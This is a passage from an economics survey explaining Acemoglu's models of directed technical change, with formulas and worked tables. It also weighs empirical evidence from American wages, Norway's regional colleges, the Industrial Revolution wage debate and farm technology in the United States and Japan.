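The version in Acemoglu's 2024 lectures has fixed numbers of skilled workers, H, and unskilled workers, L. Skilled workers make one intermediate good and unskilled workers make another. Competitive firms combine the two goods into a final product using a CES production function with elasticity of substitution ε.

Each group of workers has its own machines. Let $N_H$ be the number of different types of machine that exist for skilled workers, and $x_H(v)$ the quantity in use of type v. Output of the skilled good is

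$$Y_H = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\left(\int_0^{N_H} x_H(v)^{1-\beta}\,dv\right)H^{\beta}$$

where β lies between 0 and 1. The unskilled good has the same formula with L, $N_L$ and $x_L$. More machines of one type bring diminishing returns, but a new type does not suffer from the crowding of the old ones, so a wider range of machines makes the same workers more productive. An invention in this model is a new type of machine.

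Whoever invents a type has a permanent monopoly on it. A machine costs 1 − β to make, and with these units the most profitable price turns out to be 1, which leaves a profit of β on each machine. If the skilled good sells at price $p_H$, firms buy machines of each type until the last one adds output worth its price of 1, which happens at $p_H^{1/\beta}H$ machines. The profit from one type is therefore

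$$\pi_H = \beta\, p_H^{1/\beta} H, \qquad \pi_L = \beta\, p_L^{1/\beta} L$$

Anyone can do research. A unit of research spending yields $\eta_H$ new types of machine for skilled workers or $\eta_L$ new types for unskilled workers, and inventors choose whichever is more profitable.

### The price effect and the market-size effect

Dividing one profit by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_L} = \left(\frac{p_H}{p_L}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{H}{L}$$

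The term H/L is the market-size effect. When there are more skilled workers, a machine designed for them sells more copies, which encourages inventors to design machines for the abundant input. The term in prices is the price effect. When skilled workers are plentiful, they make more of the skilled good, so its price falls and machines for making it become less valuable. This encourages inventors to design machines for the scarce input.

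The outcome depends on how far the price falls. Working out the goods' relative price from the CES function, and leaving out constants, gives

$$\left(\frac{p_H}{p_L}\right)^{1/\beta} \propto \left(\frac{N_H H}{N_L L}\right)^{-1/\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 1 + (\varepsilon-1)\beta$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of worker. It is above 1 when ε is above 1 and below 1 when ε is below 1. Putting this into the profit ratio gives

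$$\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_L} \propto \left(\frac{N_H}{N_L}\right)^{-1/\sigma}\left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

If σ is above 1, the market-size effect is larger, and an increase in skilled workers makes inventing machines for them more profitable. If σ is below 1, the price effect is larger, and the same increase makes it more profitable to invent machines for unskilled workers, who have become relatively scarce. The exponent on $N_H/N_L$ is negative, so each new type of machine for one group makes the next one for that group less profitable.

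### What inventors do in the long run

Inventors keep developing both kinds of machine only if research on each pays equally well, which requires $\eta_H\pi_H = \eta_L\pi_L$. Solving for the ratio of technologies gives

$$\frac{N_H}{N_L} \propto \left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

If the economy starts away from this ratio, inventors develop only one kind of machine until they reach it.

For given technology, relative wages follow the same CES formula as before, with N in place of A:

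$$\frac{w_H}{w_L} \propto \left(\frac{N_H}{N_L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{-\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

Substituting the long-run technology ratio gives

$$\frac{w_H}{w_L} \propto \left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{\sigma-2}$$

Suppose now that H rises tenfold while L stays the same, and that every ratio starts at 1.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price effect on relative profit from H machines | × 0.01 | × 0.40 |
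| Market-size effect | × 10 | × 10 |
| Relative profit before any new invention | × 0.1 | × 4.0 |
| $N_H/N_L$ in the long run | × 0.32 | × 32 |
| Relative price of H with the old technology | × 0.01 | × 0.40 |
| Relative price of H with the new technology | × 0.032 | × 3.2 |
| L's cost share with the old technology (50% at first) | 91% | 20% |
| L's cost share with the new technology | 76% | 3% |

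With σ at 0.5, machines for H become a tenth as profitable as machines for L. Inventors work only on machines for L until their range has grown about 3.2-fold relative to that of machines for H. L remains very expensive relative to H, but less so than without the inventions. The formula implies a long-run elasticity of substitution of 1/(2 − σ), or about 0.67 here, so the inputs are still complements after technology has adjusted.

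With σ at 2.5, inventors work on H's machines instead. Their work raises the price of H relative to L to 3.2 times its starting level, even though the supply of H has grown tenfold.

Acemoglu distinguishes between weak and strong equilibrium bias. Weak equilibrium bias means that when an input becomes more abundant, the inventions that follow raise its relative marginal product above what it would have been with the old technology. This happens in both columns, and in this model at every σ except 1, where inventions have no effect on relative marginal products. Strong equilibrium bias means that the effect is large enough to leave the input's relative price higher than before it became more abundant. This requires σ above 2, because the exponent is σ − 2.

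Weak bias holds on both sides of 1 because σ − 1 enters the calculation twice. It determines which input inventors augment, and it also determines which input gains from being augmented. The induced change in relative marginal products is therefore proportional to H/L raised to the power

$$\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\times(\sigma-1) = \frac{(\sigma-1)^2}{\sigma}$$

which cannot be negative. It can be very small, though. With σ at 0.9, the tenfold rise in H induces inventions that raise its relative price by less than 3 per cent.

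### Is this what Hicks predicted?

Hicks expected scarce labour to lead to labour-saving inventions, and Acemoglu concludes that technology becomes biased toward the abundant input. These statements describe the same change, because when there are only two inputs, a technology biased toward one saves the other.

As in Kennedy's model, inventors save the scarce input by augmenting it when σ is below 1, and by augmenting the abundant input when σ is above 1. When the inputs are substitutes, counting inventions by the input they augment would therefore make inventors seem to neglect the scarce input, even though their work reduces the relative demand for it.

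The one real disagreement is that Hicks started from a change in relative prices, while Acemoglu starts from a change in relative quantities. These are equivalent as long as an abundant input stays cheap, but under strong bias it doesn't. In the σ = 2.5 column, H ends up both abundant and expensive, and technology is biased toward it. Comparing long-run prices with the direction of technology would then show that inventors had favoured the expensive input, contrary to Hicks's rule.

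### When inventions build on earlier ones

In the basic model, a unit of research spending yields the same number of new machine types however many already exist. Acemoglu also has a version in which a fixed number of scientists do the research and learn from past inventions. If $S_H$ of them work on machines for H, new types appear at the rate

$$\dot N_H = \eta_H\, N_H^{(1+\delta)/2}\, N_L^{(1-\delta)/2}\, S_H$$

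with a matching equation for L. The parameter δ, which he calls the degree of state dependence, measures how far research on an input's machines benefits more from past work on that input than from past work on the other. At δ = 0, both kinds of past invention help both kinds of research equally, and the earlier results hold unchanged. At δ = 1, research for H builds only on past inventions for H. Acemoglu uses δ = 1 for fossil and green energy, because better solar panels do little for coal mining.

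Scientists now divide their efforts so that $\eta_H N_H^{\delta}\pi_H = \eta_L N_L^{\delta}\pi_L$, and the two long-run results become

$$\frac{N_H}{N_L} \propto \left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{1-\delta\sigma}}, \qquad \frac{w_H}{w_L} \propto \left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-2+\delta}{1-\delta\sigma}}$$

Weak bias still always holds. The threshold for strong bias falls from 2 to 2 − δ because, in this version, each invention for an input makes the next one for that input easier.

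These formulas apply only if σ is below 1/δ. Above that, a lead in one technology makes further work on it so attractive that all research eventually goes to that technology. Acemoglu thinks this describes energy, where fossil fuels started far ahead and would keep attracting the research unless policy changed the incentives.

If σ is below 1, this instability cannot occur, and a higher δ makes invention offset more of the scarcity. The example below repeats the tenfold rise in H with σ at 0.5.

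| δ | L's technology relative to H's | Relative price of H | L's cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 3.2 | × 0.032 | 76% |
| 0.5 | × 4.6 | × 0.046 | 68% |
| 1 | × 10 | × 0.1 | 50% |

In the bottom row, L's technology improves tenfold relative to H's, and L's cost share returns to where it started, which is Kennedy's resting point. When δ is 1, the growth rates of the two technologies are $\eta_H S_H$ and $\eta_L S_L$, so moving scientists between them trades growth in one for growth in the other at a constant rate. The innovation possibility frontier is therefore a straight line, and its slope determines the long-run cost shares.

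The same special case is needed for the old result that steady growth involves purely labour-augmenting technical change. Acemoglu treats H as capital that accumulates at a constant rate. With σ below 1, inventors augment labour more than capital whatever the value of δ. But he proves that growth can settle at a constant rate only if δ is exactly 1, because with any smaller δ inventors keep augmenting capital to some extent. The model therefore still relies on an assumption about how research builds on itself, and Acemoglu acknowledges that δ is hard to measure.

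### Beyond the CES function

These results come from one particular model, so in *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* (2007) Acemoglu asked which of them hold more generally. He proved that weak relative bias does not depend on σ being constant. The result requires exactly two inputs and two technologies, one augmenting each input. The production function must be concave, meaning that it has no increasing returns, and relative marginal products must depend only on the ratio of the two effective inputs. The cost of developing the technologies must satisfy a similar condition about ratios and rise at an increasing rate.

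Let κ be the percentage by which the relative cost of a further improvement in H's technology rises when $A_H/A_L$ rises by 1 per cent. (Acemoglu calls this δ too, which invites confusion.) A 1 per cent rise in H/L then changes the relative price of H by

$$\frac{\sigma-2-\kappa}{1+\kappa\sigma}\ \text{per cent}$$

where σ and κ may now vary from one point to another. Strong bias requires σ above 2 + κ. This is the state-dependence formula with −κ in place of δ. If past inventions make the next one for the same input cheaper, strong bias is easier to get, and if the easy improvements run out, it is harder.

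The assumption that technologies augment inputs matters a good deal. Acemoglu gives a counterexample in which a single technology θ enters the production function as

$$Y = H\theta + L\theta^2$$

and costs $C_0\theta^2/2$ to develop. Take L = 1 and $C_0$ = 4, so that the best choice is θ = H/2. If H doubles from 2 to 4, θ doubles from 1 to 2. The marginal product of H, which is θ, doubles, but the marginal product of L, which is θ², quadruples. More H has led to technology biased against H in relative terms. Another of his counterexamples has inventors choosing the elasticity of substitution itself. Acemoglu suggests that changes in how whole factories or firms are organised may be of this kind, and the theorem does not cover them.

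In both counterexamples, the new technology still raises the marginal product of H, but by less than it raises that of L. Acemoglu proves that this absolute version of weak bias holds under much milder conditions. A technology's developer chooses θ to maximise output minus development cost. When H increases, the developer moves θ in whichever direction raises the marginal product of H at given quantities. A small increase in an input therefore never induces technology that is strongly input-saving for that input. The theorem covers only small changes, and Acemoglu constructs a case where it fails for a large one.

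When an input becomes more plentiful, its price can rise in absolute terms if a separate company develops the technology and sells it. This cannot happen if competitive firms choose both their inputs and their technology from a smooth range of options, because a firm's own demand curve for an input never slopes upwards. In one of Acemoglu's examples, net output is $4\sqrt{H} + H\theta - \theta^2/2$, where H is the amount of the input and θ is the technology. The developer sets θ equal to H, so when H rises from 4 to 9, the input's price rises from 5 to about 9.7. The condition for such a rise is that output net of development costs is not jointly concave in the input and the technology, which means roughly that raising both together brings increasing returns.

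### The American college premium

Acemoglu first used these ideas to explain American wages. The share of college graduates in the US labour force grew rapidly in the 1970s, and the college premium (how much more graduates earn than other workers) fell. In the 1980s wage inequality rose sharply. *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998) proposes that the influx of graduates may have contributed to both changes. At first, more graduates competed for jobs that used existing technology, and their relative pay fell. Their larger number then made it more profitable to develop technology for them, which pushed their relative pay back up.

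How far the relative wage recovers depends on parameters that nobody knows well. The usual estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled workers, 1.4 to 2, are too low for strong bias in the basic model. Suppose σ is 1.6 and the ratio of graduates to other workers doubles. The graduates' relative wage first falls by 35 per cent. After technology adjusts, it is 24 per cent below its original level if δ is 0, and 41 per cent above it if δ is 0.5. If δ is 0, as Acemoglu notes, some other source of skill-biased technology would also be needed to explain a premium that rose above its old level.

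Acemoglu applies the same reasoning to the nineteenth century, when interchangeable parts replaced skilled artisans in making firearms, then clocks, locks, sewing machines and eventually bicycles. The number of unskilled workers seems to have grown greatly then, so the model would predict technology biased toward them. One mechanism could therefore explain two opposite episodes, but these are broad national trends with many possible causes. Causation could also run the other way, since a high college premium encourages more people to go to college. A better test needs an increase in skilled workers that did not come from rising demand for them.

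### Norway's new colleges

Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2018), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, found such an increase in Norway. The country had only four universities in the 1960s and could not meet the demand for places, so parliament opened regional colleges with two- and three-year courses. The study covers 15 municipalities, out of nearly 400, where a college opened between 1967 and 1981. Eight years after opening, the average college's full-time enrolment was about a quarter of the number of college-educated workers in its area in 1970. Almost none of the staff had doctorates, and the colleges did virtually no research, so any effect on local technology had to come mainly through their graduates.

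For each of the 15 municipalities, Carneiro and colleagues constructed a synthetic control, a weighted average of other municipalities in the same part of the country. They chose the weights so that the control matched the real municipality's composition and its trends over the five years before the college opened. Later differences between the two are estimates of the college's effect.

After ten years, the share of workers under 35 with some college education was nearly 4 percentage points higher than in the controls. The share had hardly changed among older workers, but older graduates' earnings rose substantially relative to those of older workers without a college education. Older workers are a useful comparison because they are imperfect substitutes for young workers, so the new graduates put little downward pressure on older graduates' pay. Young graduates' relative earnings were close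 to those in the controls at first and later exceeded them. After 15 years, the relative wages of skilled workers were about 10 percentage points higher than in the controls.

Carneiro and colleagues separated the effects of supply and technology by assuming that technology did not respond for the first two years after a college opened. They used wage changes in those years to estimate σ, then attributed to technology the later wage changes that supply could not explain. They estimated that, with supply held constant, technology raised the relative wage of skilled workers by an extra 1.5 per cent a year. Assuming a delay of three or four years gave similar results.

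They also estimated productivity from the output and inputs of manufacturing plants, without using wages. By that measure, skilled workers' marginal product rose by about 40 percentage points relative to that of unskilled workers over 15 years, four times the increase in relative wages. Carneiro and colleagues attribute the difference to Norway's centralised wage bargaining, though the two figures also come from different statistical methods.

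This is good evidence that a larger supply of skilled workers can increase the demand for them, but it fits Acemoglu's formulas much less well. The study's estimate of σ is 1.07, far below 2. If δ is 0, doubling the relative number of skilled workers at this σ should induce inventions that raise their relative wage by only about 0.3 per cent in total. State dependence could produce strong bias at this σ only if δ lay between 0.93 and 0.935. If technology had begun to respond within two years, the true σ would be lower still, because the early wage changes would understate the effect of supply.

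Carneiro and colleagues interpret their results with a different model, also based on Acemoglu's 2007 framework. Firms choose between two existing technologies, and the more skill-intensive one is worth its extra cost only if there are enough skilled workers. Crossing that threshold can raise skilled wages without δ having to take a particular value. But firms in this model are adopting a technology that already exists, so the result doesn't depend on invention. The 2018 abstract of *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change* ended by suggesting that the long-run demand for skill slopes upward, a phrase the journal version's abstract omits.

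Firms in the affected areas also spent over 80 per cent more on research and development, which suggests that they did more than adopt existing technology. That estimate comes from surveys of mainly larger manufacturers in selected years, starting after the first colleges had opened. The surveys measured research spending and staff, but not whether the research was meant to make skilled workers more productive. The best hint about the direction of technical change comes from what the colleges taught. Nine offered degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and skilled workers' relative earnings rose only in the areas around those nine. The other six colleges also increased the number of young graduates, though by less, and had little effect on pay. Local industry may have influenced which subjects a college offered, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If it holds up,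 the effect depended on the supply of people whose skills complemented new technology, and a model with a single kind of skilled worker cannot distinguish them from other graduates.

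## When scarcity speeds up invention and when it slows it

Firms near Norway's new colleges spent more on research after skilled workers became plentiful, whereas Habakkuk believed that American technology advanced faster because workers were scarce. Both could be right, because the theorems on bias concern only the direction of technology. Scarce labour always biases technology against labour, either because inventors do more work on machines that replace workers or because they do less work on machines that make workers more valuable.

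Acemoglu proved in 2010 that scarce labour raises the level of technology if technology is strongly labour-saving, meaning that an improvement lowers the marginal product of labour. Scarce labour lowers the level of technology if technology is strongly labour-complementary, meaning that an improvement raises the marginal product of labour.

### Who chooses the technology

Let L be the supply of labour and θ the level of technology, with all other inputs fixed. Output before development costs is G(L, θ), developing the technology costs C(θ), and both rise with θ. Acemoglu counts a rise in θ as an advance only if it would raise net output (output minus all costs of the technology) with the original supply of labour. Whether it does so depends on who chooses θ, and he considers three settings.

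In a competitive economy where each firm chooses and pays for its own technology, the firm receives the whole benefit. It chooses θ to maximise G − C, which is also the economy's net output. Near this maximum, a small change in θ has almost no effect on net output, and a larger change can only reduce it. If British and American firms had the same methods to choose from, the American methods would have lowered net output in Britain, where labour was less scarce, since British firms would otherwise have adopted them. American technology would therefore have been different but not more advanced.

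In another setting, each firm's choice of technology also adds to knowledge that other firms use. A firm stops improving its technology when its own gain no longer covers the cost, even though other firms would still benefit. Any further improvement (a rise in θ) therefore increases net output.

In the setting Acemoglu uses most, a monopoly develops the technology and sells machines that embody it. The monopoly's profit is G − C, while the economy's net output is mG − C, where m is greater than 2. Because the monopoly receives only part of the value it creates, it also stops raising θ too early, and a further rise would be an advance.

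The theorem takes only a few lines to prove when θ is a single number. The monopoly's best choice, θ*, satisfies

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta}(L,\theta^*) = C'(\theta^*)$$

This must still hold after L changes. Differentiating both sides with respect to L and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dL} = \frac{\partial^2 G/\partial L\,\partial\theta}{C''(\theta^*) - \partial^2 G/\partial\theta^2}$$

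The numerator is the effect of better technology on the marginal product of labour. The denominator is positive because θ* is a maximum, so the numerator determines the sign. When L falls, θ* rises if better technology lowers the marginal product of labour and falls if better technology raises it.

### Machines that help workers and machines that replace them

In most standard growth models, scarce labour discourages invention. When new technology comes in the form of capital goods, those goods are less productive with fewer workers to use them, so firms install fewer. In models where inventors sell to the whole economy, a smaller workforce means a smaller market. With a Cobb–Douglas production function, better technology always raises the marginal product of labour, so an improvement in technology adds less to output when labour is scarce.

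The table compares a Cobb–Douglas case with an example of Acemoglu's in which technology moves tasks from workers to capital. Capital and land are fixed at 1, the cost of technology is 3θ²/2 in both cases, and the labour supply falls from 1/64 to 1/125.

| | Technology helps workers | Technology replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Output before development costs | $3\theta L^{1/3}$ | $3[\theta + (1-\theta)L^{1/3}]$ |
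| Marginal product of labour | $\theta L^{-2/3}$ | $(1-\theta)L^{-2/3}$ |
| Technology before the fall in labour | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Technology after it | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Wage before | 4 | 4 |
| Wage after, with the old technology | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Wage after, with the new technology | 5 | 5 |

Wages follow the same path in both columns, even though technology advances in one and retreats in the other. So evidence that labour was expensive, or that wages later fell, cannot show whether scarcity encouraged invention.

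In Acemoglu's version of the example, a minimum wage of 5 causes the fall in employment. An imposed high wage has the same effect on technology as scarce labour, as long as employers still want fewer workers at higher wages after technology has adjusted. Under strong bias, a smaller workforce instead leads to lower wages, so scarce labour and an imposed wage rise can affect technology differently.

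With a CES production function and constant returns to scale, capital-augmenting technology is never strongly labour-saving. Labour-augmenting technology is strongly labour-saving only if labour's share of costs is below 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If labour makes up 60 per cent of costs, σ must be below 0.4, which is lower than most estimates for American manufacturing as a whole. At those estimates, scarce labour would shift invention towards augmenting labour rather than capital, but would reduce both kinds of invention.

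Models in which machines take over whole tasks are more favourable to Habakkuk. In Zeira (2005), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, workers can make a unit of good i with l(i) units of labour and k(i) units of capital, or a machine consisting of m(i) units of capital can make it without labour. With wage w and capital cost R, producers want the machine if

$$R\,m(i) \le R\,k(i) + w\,l(i)$$

Suppose three tasks each take ten hours by hand, and machines could do them for $50, $120 and $300 respectively. At a wage of $10 an hour, doing a task by hand costs $100, so only the $50 machine is worth using. At $15 an hour the $120 machine is worth using too, and above $30 an hour all three are.

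Mechanising one task increases its output, which makes workers in the remaining tasks more valuable. Their wages rise, and the next machine becomes profitable. Whether this continues depends on how productive the economy is overall, and if productivity is too low, it never starts. Zeira's earlier model, in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), covered only the adoption of machines. The basic 2005 model includes invention but assumes it is free, so inventors produce a machine as soon as someone wants to use it.

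A machine that replaces workers may not be strongly labour-saving, because it also raises total output, which can make the remaining workers more valuable. Acemoglu finds that technology is always strongly labour-saving in one version of the task model. In that version, production also needs a fixed input such as land, and there are diminishing returns to labour and capital together. With a monopoly supplier but no such input, whether technology is strongly labour-saving depends on labour's share of income and the cost of further mechanisation.

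Wages have risen along with technology for two centuries. Acemoglu accepts that this makes labour-complementary technology seem more plausible, but it does not rule out strongly labour-saving technology. In a model he constructs, replacing workers lowers wages at first but also adds to a stock of knowledge that later raises them.

### Habakkuk's claim again

Habakkuk can be right about the pace of American invention only if American machines lowered the marginal product of labour. Firms must also have been inventing too little to begin with, because of spillovers or the market power of machine makers.

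Technology can be strongly labour-saving in some industries and labour-complementary in others. In Acemoglu's model with several industries, scarce labour raises wages everywhere, and technology advances in the first kind of industry and declines in the second. This would fit the finding that the impressive machinery was found in only a few American trades, but would not support a claim about American technology as a whole.

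### High wages and the Industrial Revolution

Robert Allen's argument about the spinning jenny is part of his wider account of the Industrial Revolution, in which manufacturers mechanised to replace expensive British labour with capital and cheap energy (*The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, 2013). He calculates that the jenny was profitable in England but not in France. The argument holds only if spinners were expensive relative to the machine. For high wages to have sped up invention as well as steered it, the machinery also had to be strongly labour-saving.

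Some evidence supports the latter condition. Allen reports that hand spinners' earnings fell in the 1780s, when they faced competition from machines, and that many lost their work. Acemoglu thinks technology may well have been strongly labour-saving in that period, even if it no longer is. But a fall in one group's earnings does not show that the marginal product of labour fell across the economy.

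Whether spinners were expensive is more disputed. Allen had assumed that a good full-time spinner produced a pound of yarn a day and earned 8 pence for it. In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider assembled 4,283 observations of spinners' daily pay, including payments recorded in account books. Most of the payments they found from around 1750 were below 8 pence, and spinners earned little even compared with other working women.

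In *Spinning their Wheels*, a reply to an earlier version of the dataset, Allen (2018) objected that the records do not show how many hours the women worked. He assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time and so earned about 3.2 pence a day, which agrees well with the recorded earnings after 1730. He also argued that the output figures came largely from spinning schools and charity schemes, whose workers were learners or too unproductive to support themselves. Finally, he pointed out that if spinners had been cheap, a machine that saved their labour would have been less worth buying.

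Humphries and Schneider answer that manufacturers paid spinners by the pound of yarn, so the cost of spinning did not depend on how long a woman took. In 2,187 observations of these piece rates, they find no significant trend and no jump around 1760, shortly before the main spinning inventions. Allen's earlier series showed spinners' daily earnings peaking at 12 pence around 1770, but he has since dropped that figure, and the rest of the series is flat from 1750 to 1779.

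The piece rates are the strongest evidence against Allen, because his point about hours does not affect them. They make it unlikely that a sudden rise in the cost of spinning prompted the inventions. He dates the rise in women's wages to around 1700, which would leave a gap of about 60 years between that rise and the inventions to explain.

British spinning could still have been more expensive than spinning elsewhere. Allen uses figures that the agricultural writer Arthur Young collected in the 1780s to calculate that English spinners could buy a third more with their pay than French spinners could. But those figures date from after the jenny's invention, and Humphries and Schneider distrust commentators such as Young, whose figures tend to be higher than recorded payments. Allen's calculation also compares what wages could buy, while the incentive to mechanise depends on wages relative to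 the cost of machines.

Historians disagree about men's wages too. Stephenson (2018), in *‘Real’ wages?*, found that London building workers earned substantially less than the standard wage series indicate. Allen (2019), in *Real wages once more*, replied that any correction would not significantly change England's position relative to the rest of the world. Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, maintained that the new evidence shows English wages were no higher than those elsewhere in Europe.

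Comparisons within England also count against Allen. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, studied 41 English counties and found that the textile industry grew where wages had been low in the 1760s and mechanical skills were plentiful. Where wages in the 1760s were 1 per cent higher, the share of men working in textiles in 1831 was about 6 per cent smaller. On Allen's reasoning, the machines should have been most profitable in the high-wage counties, but those counties lost their textile industries. This evidence concerns where manufacturers used the machines, however, and inventors may have responded to wages in the country as a whole.

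The same study suggests that Britain's advantage was an abundance of skilled metalworkers, who cost less to employ there than in France. If new machinery made these workers more productive, Acemoglu's theorem implies that having more of them would encourage invention. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) likewise accept that high wages may have steered inventors towards saving labour, but doubt that wages can explain the growth of useful knowledge that made so many inventions possible.

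### Regulation that makes pollution expensive

Michael Porter proposed in 1991 that stricter environmental regulation leads firms to innovate and can make them more productive. A tax on pollution resembles scarcity because it makes firms pay for something they had used for free. Acemoglu points out that regulation cannot raise the profits of a single firm that is already maximising them. But regulating a whole industry could raise profits if firms had been investing too little in technology.

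In his version, a monopoly develops green technology that reduces pollution, and firms pay a tax on what they still emit. A higher tax makes the technology more valuable, so the monopoly develops it further. If the tax starts at or near zero, the monopoly has developed the technology too little, and the induced improvement raises net output even ignoring the environmental benefit. But the technology may already be past the level that is best for output if the tax is high, and improving it further would then reduce output.

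Porter is right, then, only if someone is already developing green technology that also raises ordinary output, and regulation starts from a low level. Even then, the result covers only the change in technology. In the same model, the tax leads firms to buy fewer machines at any given level of technology, so total output could still fall. The model also leaves out other kinds of research that green research might crowd out.

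## Evidence from farming

Economists first tested induced innovation at length in farming, where they have also rejected it most often. Farm output is fairly easy to measure because crops have changed less than most manufactured goods, and records of land, labour, machinery and fertiliser go back to the nineteenth century. Farming fits Acemoglu's models poorly in one respect, because much of the research has been done by public research stations, which do not sell their inventions for profit.

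### Japan's seeds and America's machines

In *Factor Prices and Technical Change in Agricultural Development*, Hayami and Ruttan (1970) compared the United States, which had plenty of land and few farm workers, with Japan, where land was scarce. They argued that each country developed technology to save its scarce input. American inventors produced machines such as the reaper and the combine harvester, which let one worker farm more land. Japanese plant breeders produced varieties that yielded more per hectare when heavily fertilised.

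A companion paper, Hayami and Ruttan's *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development* (1971), gives the figures.

| | US 1880 | US 1960 | Japan 1880 | Japan 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arable land per male worker (hectares) | 10 | 46 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Power per male worker (horsepower) | 1.8 | 40.9 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Fertiliser per hectare (kg of nutrients) | 1.5 | 41.6 | 13 | 260 |
| Output per male worker (1880 = 100) | 100 | 680 | 100 | 453 |
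| Output per hectare (1880 = 100) | 100 | 143 | 100 | 280 |

Output per worker equals output per hectare times hectares per worker. In the United States, hectares per worker rose 4.6-fold and output per hectare rose 1.4-fold. In Japan, hectares per worker rose 1.6-fold and output per hectare rose 2.8-fold. American output per hectare fell by 28 per cent between 1880 and 1920.

Hayami and Ruttan argued that prices could guide public research because farmers press research stations for ways to use less of whatever input has become expensive. This works best where farmers are well organised and research is decentralised, as in the United States, where each state's station tried to keep its own farmers competitive. The scientists do not need to watch prices themselves, as long as solving farmers' problems brings them money or prestige.

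Price changes did not always lead to new technology. By the 1960s fertiliser was cheaper relative to rice in Southeast Asia than it had been in Japan at the start of the century, yet Southeast Asian rice yields remained low. Hayami and Ruttan argued that this was because traditional varieties gained little from extra fertiliser and the region lacked the research institutions to breed better ones quickly.

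For their statistical test, they used observations at five-year intervals to relate the ratio of two inputs to their relative prices. In the United States, prices accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in land and power per worker. The price of fertiliser relative to land accounted for almost 90 per cent of the variation in fertiliser per hectare, and the relationship in Japan was very similar. But the regressions for land and power per worker worked poorly in Japan, perhaps because those ratios had changed too little.

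These regressions measure the inputs farmers used and do not directly measure invention. To infer invention from input use, Hayami and Ruttan assumed that with fixed technology farmers could barely substitute one input for another, so changes this large had to come from new methods. Binswanger objected that near-fixed proportions may hold for a single crop or task but probably not for a whole farm, which can change what it grows and how. Ordinary substitution could produce the elasticities of substitution that Hayami and Ruttan estimated. The largest was only 1.3, between American machinery and labour, and all the others were below 1.

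### Binswanger's measured biases

Hans Binswanger therefore tried to separate the two effects, in work that led to a well-known article in 1974. The working paper Binswanger (1972), *The Measurement of Biased Technical Change in the Many Factors Case*, covers land, labour, machinery, fertiliser and all other inputs. For each one it calculates

$$B_i = \Delta s_i - \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,\Delta\ln w_j$$

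Here $s_i$ is input i's cost share, $w_j$ is the price of input j, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the effect of that price on the share with technology held fixed. If higher wages alone would have raised labour's share by 1 percentage point, but the share fell by 2 points, the bias is −3 points and technology has saved labour.

This is one way to avoid the identification problem, because the γ terms are not estimated from the long-run trends. Binswanger estimated them by comparing 39 American states or groups of states in 1949, 1954, 1959 and 1964. He then applied them to American data for 1912 to 1968 and Japanese data for 1893 to 1962. The table shows what each cost share would have become if prices had stayed constant, as a percentage of its level around 1912.

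| Input | United States, 1968 | Japan, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 91 | 84 |
| Labour | 66 | 90 |
| Machinery, including draught animals | 212 | 66 |
| Fertiliser | about 380 | 129 |

Technical change in Japan and the United States had opposite biases for machinery. Japan's bias towards fertiliser came mostly before 1920, while America's continued for decades afterwards. If scientific progress alone had determined these biases, they should have been similar in both countries. Binswanger concluded that economic conditions determined them to a very large extent.

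That is a weaker claim than Hicks's, and some of the results contradict his. American machinery prices rose as fast as farm wages, while Japanese machinery prices fell. Yet technology became biased towards machinery in the United States and against it in Japan, the reverse of what one would expect from relative prices. Binswanger called this a puzzle and suggested that interest rates, the size of the market or the absolute level of relative prices must also matter. He had also expected a strong land-saving bias in Japan but found a slight one. He explained this afterwards by suggesting that Japan had used up the easy ways to save land before 1893.

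The method also depends on using γ terms from post-war America for Japan in the 1890s. When Binswanger used the same estimates to work out how effective each unit of fertiliser had become, he got negative numbers, which make no sense. He thought the bias series could still hold despite this, and a second method gave similar results for the United States after 1948. States with expensive labour may also have already been using different technology, in which case the γ terms include some of the response to prices that he wanted to isolate. Kopp and Smith (1985), in *The measurement of non-neutral technological change*, describe the bias as whatever prices do not explain, so better-educated farmers and improved soil can contribute to it along with invention.

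### Settlement, crops and shared trends

National averages can also change without any farm changing its methods. Suppose farms in one region use 10 hectares per worker and farms in another use 40. If the second region's share of workers rises from a tenth to a half, the national average rises from 13 hectares to 25, even though nobody has invented or bought a machine. American farming was spreading across the continent for much of the period that Hayami and Ruttan studied.

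Olmstead and Rhode (1993), in *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture*, used new state and regional data for 1880 to 1980 and found no support for the hypothesis. They pointed instead to settlement, changing crop patterns and investment in better plants and animals. Their later book, *Creating Abundance*, argues that biological innovations were transforming farming throughout the United States, which undermines the simple contrast between mechanical innovation in America and biological innovation in Japan. Slow growth in yields is poor evidence that breeders were idle, because farmers moving onto drier land or facing new pests might need better varieties just to keep yields from falling.

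Time-series economists objected that fertiliser getting cheaper while farmers used more of it doesn't show that one affected the other, because any two series that trend for 80 years will be correlated. Cointegration analysis is meant to deal with this by testing whether the series keep returning to a stable relationship after they drift apart. In *Testing the induced innovation hypothesis using cointegration analysis* (1995), Machado applied it to American farming from 1948 to 1983 and found little support for induced innovation.

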